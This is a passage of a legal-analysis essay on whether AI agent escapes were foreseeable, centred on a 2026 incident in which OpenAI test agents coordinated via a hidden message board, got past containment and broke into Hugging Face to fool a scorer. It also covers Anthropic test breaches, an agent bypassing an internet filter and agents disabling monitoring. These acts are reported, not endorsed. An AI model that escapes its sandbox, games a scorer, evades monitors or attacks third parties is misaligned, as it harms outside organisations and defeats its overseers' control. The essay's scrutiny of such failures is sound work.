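| Before July, undated | Disconnected monitoring | Unclear | Unclear | One unnamed source |

The Medicare case shows why the dates matter. If OpenAI found the access only when it searched old logs in August, the logs would be evidence that it could have known about the access in June, but not that it did know.

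### The attorneys general's claim

On 3 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues from other states told Sam Altman in a letter that OpenAI was "on notice of the risks". All 15 are Republicans, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. They listed three red flags: the notes, the disconnected monitoring, and staff who sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from many tests running at once.

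All three come from the same Reuters article. Reuters also wrote that it could not establish whether the notes and the disconnected monitoring were connected to the agent that attacked Hugging Face. The letter leaves that out. OpenAI told Reuters that the reporting contained "several inaccuracies", but didn't answer when asked what they were.

The disconnected monitoring is especially hard to assess because Reuters' wording leaves open whether a model or an engineer switched it off. If a model did, that was a serious warning about the model, but if an engineer did so to fix a fault, it was a warning about the company's procedures. The flag about overworked staff doesn't concern any model's behaviour, but it may be the most useful of the three to a plaintiff, because a company that knows it can't keep up with its logs has little reason to feel reassured when nobody reports a problem.

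The attorneys general didn't have to prove any of this in their letter, because they were only asking OpenAI to keep its documents, protect whistleblowers and stop this kind of hacking test until it showed that it could run one safely. A press report is a reasonable basis for such a request, though not for a verdict. Three weeks later, OpenAI's technical report provided much better evidence than the letter had cited. The messages described in the report may well include the notes Reuters had heard about.

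### OpenAI's account

OpenAI attributes the attack to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a very long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their own goals. It says it had tested the environment and that the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. It also calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking somebody without authorisation.

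Some outsiders support parts of this. Joshua Saxe, who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that the testing was "totally normal" and that the change was in the models' ability. One of the three independent investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "an absolutely wild incident" and described what was surprising about it. If people who study such agents for a living were surprised, a jury should hesitate to decide that anyone could have foreseen it.

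But the same three factors had already come together in May on OpenAI's own systems, where agents with impossible tasks kept trying, left one another messages and reached the internet. Saxe's point about normal practice is not a complete defence either, as *The T.J. Hooper* shows. If everyone knew the models had become more capable, that was a reason to re-examine tests designed for weaker ones.

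OpenAI's wording may cause it trouble in court. Its technical report says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Its blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should have". A plaintiff would quote the blog post, because lawyers use "should have" to describe constructive knowledge. OpenAI would point to the phrase about hindsight, because jurors are supposed to set hindsight aside. The difference may be no more than careless drafting. Another sentence in the post will be harder to explain away, because it says, with no qualification about hindsight, that weaknesses in the response to early warning signs contributed to the incident.

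### What OpenAI could have done

OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning. It used them on many training runs and most internal coding but not on these tests, though it clearly could have. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But the company had improved the monitors after the attack, using what it had learned about this behaviour, so that result doesn't show how well the early July version would have done.

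Another option was to remove the tasks that looked impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. ExploitGym's developers had warned that some tasks might be impossible. But removing all 198 would have made the test worse at revealing new abilities, because the hardest solvable tasks are the ones that reveal them. OpenAI also discovered the link between unsolved tasks and the message board only afterwards.

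The simplest precaution was to leave the tests off after 5 July until someone had read the agents' messages to one another. Suppose, with invented figures, that two more weeks of delay would have cost $20 million, that a break-in at another company would cause an average of $200 million in damage, and that the delay would have prevented it. Under Learned Hand's formula, OpenAI should have waited if the chance of a break-in was above 10%. Someone who knew that agents had reached the internet in May and taken over the store in June would surely have estimated a higher chance than that, but someone who knew only about the takeover and believed the repair had worked might not have.

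A lot depends on whether a court combines what different employees knew. American courts usually treat what employees learn in their jobs as the company's knowledge, but they disagree on whether to combine pieces of information held by people who never spoke to each other. This may not matter much for negligence, because a jury can find it careless that the May team and the July responders had no way to share what they knew.

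The June alert is harder to judge. One would expect an agent in a hacking test to scan a network, and if responders saw dozens of such alerts a month, letting the run continue was understandable. But if this was the only alert that mentioned a message board shared by agents meant to be isolated, letting the run continue was a bad mistake.

### Three descriptions of the same attack

In the July event, AI agents misbehaved in a test and caused trouble outside the company, which any expert would have expected to happen sooner or later. But nobody seems to have predicted the details. Hundreds of agents organised themselves through a hidden message board and entered Hugging Face through previously unknown flaws to try to fool a scorer.

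The intermediate description is that agents in a hacking test get onto the internet and break into someone else's systems. In early July, an outside expert had evidence that models cheated and evaded monitoring, but apparently no public example of a developer's own test ending in a break-in. But OpenAI's staff knew, between them, that agents had reached the internet and that agents in this particular test had taken over a service connected to it. Under this description, the attack was foreseeable to OpenAI. A court that follows *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, the case of the exploding lamp, would not require anyone to have predicted the message board.

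The expert standard from *Borel* adds little to this. In July 2026 OpenAI knew more than outside specialists did, so the question is what it did with what it knew.

### When one company's accident warns the others

Models from developers other than OpenAI also broke into real systems during tests. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April, and that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. According to *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026), Meta also said its models had hacked real systems in tests before release. Google reportedly disclosed a breach as well.

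Anthropic's tests went wrong before OpenAI's did, but this was not disclosed until more than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. The earlier failures therefore can't help to show that OpenAI should have known of the risk, because a developer can't read a rival's private logs.

For Anthropic, the relevant date is when its own staff found out or could have. Anthropic may have had less warning than OpenAI, but the precaution it needed was probably simpler. Before starting a test that is supposed to be offline, an engineer can try to reach an outside website from inside it. That check takes almost no time, whereas finding an unknown flaw in another company's software can take specialists weeks. A jury could therefore find Anthropic's accident less foreseeable than OpenAI's but easier to prevent.

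OpenAI admitted its part in the attack on 21 July, which put every developer running similar tests on notice. The warning was strongest for companies that gave capable agents hacking tasks and let them install software through a shared service, and much weaker for a firm whose chatbot books hotel rooms. Developers would need some time to react, perhaps a few days to check their network boundaries and longer to search old logs. By mid-August, a company still running such tests without having done either would have been hard to defend.

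Some of the year's incidents involved outside testers, which complicates this. *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) recounts that, in the week after OpenAI's admission, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that a model had tried to breach the institute's test infrastructure to find answers to an impossible benchmark. (Porcaro would make developers strictly liable, so that nobody would have to argue about foreseeability.) Other incidents involved Irregular, the security company that had tested GPT-5.3-Codex. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI said that the incidents involving Irregular and the UK institute were separate from the Hugging Face attack.

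A contractor that works for several developers may learn of a danger before most of them do, but confidentiality may stop it from telling the others. Whether a court treats the contractor's knowledge as the client's would probably depend on whether the contractor's job included reporting such problems. Developers can avoid this dispute by requiring contractors to report every escape immediately.

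Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months afterwards, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. California claims that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing but disclosed only 27 cases publicly, according to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese report citing NBC News. If so, rivals could learn from only about a third of the cases.

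Suppose each of four developers independently has a 20% chance of noticing an escape in a given half-year. If all four share their incidents promptly, each developer's chance of getting a warning rises from 20% to 59%. Secrecy therefore leaves rivals more exposed to a danger while giving them a better legal excuse for not knowing about it. OpenAI published a new disclosure framework on 16 September and promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

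### The September recurrence

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported on 1 September that laboratories could not guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments. By then OpenAI had called the July attack a "warning shot", so it could no longer claim that such escapes were unforeseeable.

In another incident on 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot, as Press Trust of India (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other work in which its most capable models used tools.

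A company that knows about a risk is not necessarily careless when it materialises. Since July, OpenAI had tightened its network security and begun requiring monitors on all tool-using training and tests of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, it expected staff to pause the work if they couldn't show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A query to a chatbot is also far less serious than a break-in.

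However, OpenAI had let some work resume while it was still building its new protections. Whether this was reasonable depends largely on how hard OpenAI had tried to break the filter before relying on it. If an escape like this had seriously hurt someone, the victim's lawyer would have sought punitive damages, arguing that OpenAI knew of the danger and carried on.

According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. From that date OpenAI also had actual knowledge that this safeguard could fail, so the monitors are a weaker defence for anything that happens later.

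| Event | Broad: an agent in a test causes trouble outside | Middle: it gets onto the internet and enters others' systems | Narrow: this route and target | Precautions then available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests, from April | Foreseeable | Arguable | Probably not foreseeable | Check that the test is offline |
| OpenAI, July | Foreseeable | Foreseeable to OpenAI; doubtful for an outside expert | Not foreseeable | Keep the tests off after 5 July; run the existing monitors |
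| Similar tests elsewhere, after 21 July | Foreseeable | Foreseeable | Partly, for users of the same package store | Check network boundaries and old logs |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Known | Known, though this agent only queried a chatbot | Probably not foreseeable | Attack the filter before relying on it; pause for longer |

### Investigations and claims

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Malicious intent could matter in a criminal case, but a negligence claim doesn't require it.

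Alabama, one of the 15 states behind the August letter, subpoenaed OpenAI later that month. California opened an investigation in September and announced a subpoena at the start of October, a day after reports of a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into several developers, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company a year earlier, has also served a subpoena, Baker (2026) reported on 2 November in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.

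California's suit of 16 November was the first by a state over the attacks. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. The allegation covers both kinds of knowledge, because "ignored" fits the responders who saw signs and let the run continue on 27 June, while "missed" fits the leaders who hadn't heard about the message board. According to the Russian news report *Калифорния подала в суд на OpenAI из-за атаки ИИ-агентов на Hugging Face* (2026), the state also says that OpenAI itself had warned of AI cyberattacks for almost ten years. Those warnings help show that the risk was foreseeable under the broad description, but they do little to show it under the other two.

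A few days earlier, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to halt further AI development, arguing that the companies can't adequately control what they build (Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности* reports the claim). The plaintiffs will have to show that what went wrong at one company is evidence about the other three.

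No court had tested California's allegations when the state filed them. If the case reaches discovery, the most useful documents will probably be the on-call notes from 27 June and whatever OpenAI's staff wrote when they decided to restart the tests on 7 July.
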